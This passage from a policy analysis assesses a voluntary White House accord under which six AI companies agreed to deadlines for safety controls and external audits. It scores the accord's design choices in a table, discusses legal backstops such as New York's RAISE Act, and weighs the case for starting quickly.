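Officials could still react. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, the task force responsible for AI policy, has a working group on the accord led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the task force's leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They were referring to late notice of incidents and poor responses to them, and they named no penalty. The task force did not discuss new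 laws or rules at its first official meeting.

The public would find it hard to tell whether a company had met most of the dates, though it could see whether the company had announced its process for controls. A company can form a team, hire an auditor, write internal standards and hold a board meeting without telling anyone outside, and the published terms do not clearly require it to disclose these steps. Officials may learn more. Faisal reports that the task force and the companies will communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which is efficient but gives outsiders no direct view. Another official, Emil Michael, is building a system for companies to report hacks and other problems to the government, which would reveal accidents rather than missed deadlines.

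Measured against the nine design choices, the accord looks thin.

| Design choice | White House accord |
|---|---|
| Final date | None |
| Default rule | Nothing happens automatically after a missed date |
| Who decides on more time | No stated procedure; officials and companies agreed the current dates together |
| Proof of effort | None required |
| Price for an extension | None |
| Intermediate milestones | Several, but they stop before working controls or a finished audit |
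| Help with costs | No fund, which matters little for companies this rich |
| Reporting by name | A public announcement of the process for controls, and little else |
| Legal duty if the promise fails | None in the accord, which only suggests that a law may make sense later |

Law outside the accord fills part of the last gap. New York's RAISE Act, which requires developers to publish safety protocols, applies from the day after the accord's first deadline. Voluntary commitments can also acquire legal weight. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that they can come to shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. A court deciding whether a developer had been careful might ask why it had no outside auditor when its main rivals did, but that would require a lawsuit and probably some harm to sue over.

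As of 4 December, the first deadline is 27 days away, so none of the four outcomes applies yet. The companies will probably meet most of the December deadlines, because forming a team, signing a contract and announcing a process require little of them. Meeting those deadlines would be weak evidence that they will finish the audits or act on unwelcome findings.

### The case for starting quickly

The accord's supporters can reasonably answer that a weak scheme now is better than a strong one that never takes effect, as happened with Colorado's original act. If the six companies meet their deadlines, several of the world's leading AI developers will have external auditors 93 days after signing.

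Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology, The Western Journal reported. His approval is to be expected, since he signed it. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, Londono (2026) also considers it positive in many ways but notes that it leaves other questions about governing AI unanswered. Even Desai finds it encouraging, because AI companies have mostly evaluated their own technology until now.

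Starting quickly also produces experience, as the first audits of larger American companies' internal controls did. Six early AI audits could show what information auditors need, how long the work takes and which tests reveal nothing. Legislators could then write a better law. Smaller developers would benefit too. Desai warns that an expensive process would shut them out.

The short deadlines also help. Companies had only 28 days' notice of the December date, which left little time to lobby for a later one. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes the news site Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. That seems right, because nobody could have called a company late before 3 December.

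But these benefits depend on what happens after January. Legislators will learn little from the first audits if the reports stay secret, and the accord could weaken the case for a law if politicians treat the hiring of auditors as proof that the problem is solved. The officials and companies could prevent much of this at their next meeting while keeping the accord voluntary. They could set a date for the first completed audit, publish each auditor's name and the scope of its work, and agree that any company asking for more time must do so publicly and give reasons. The task force could check on progress when its 120-day period, counted from the adoption of its charter on 15 October, ends on 12 February 2027, twelve days after the accord's last date.
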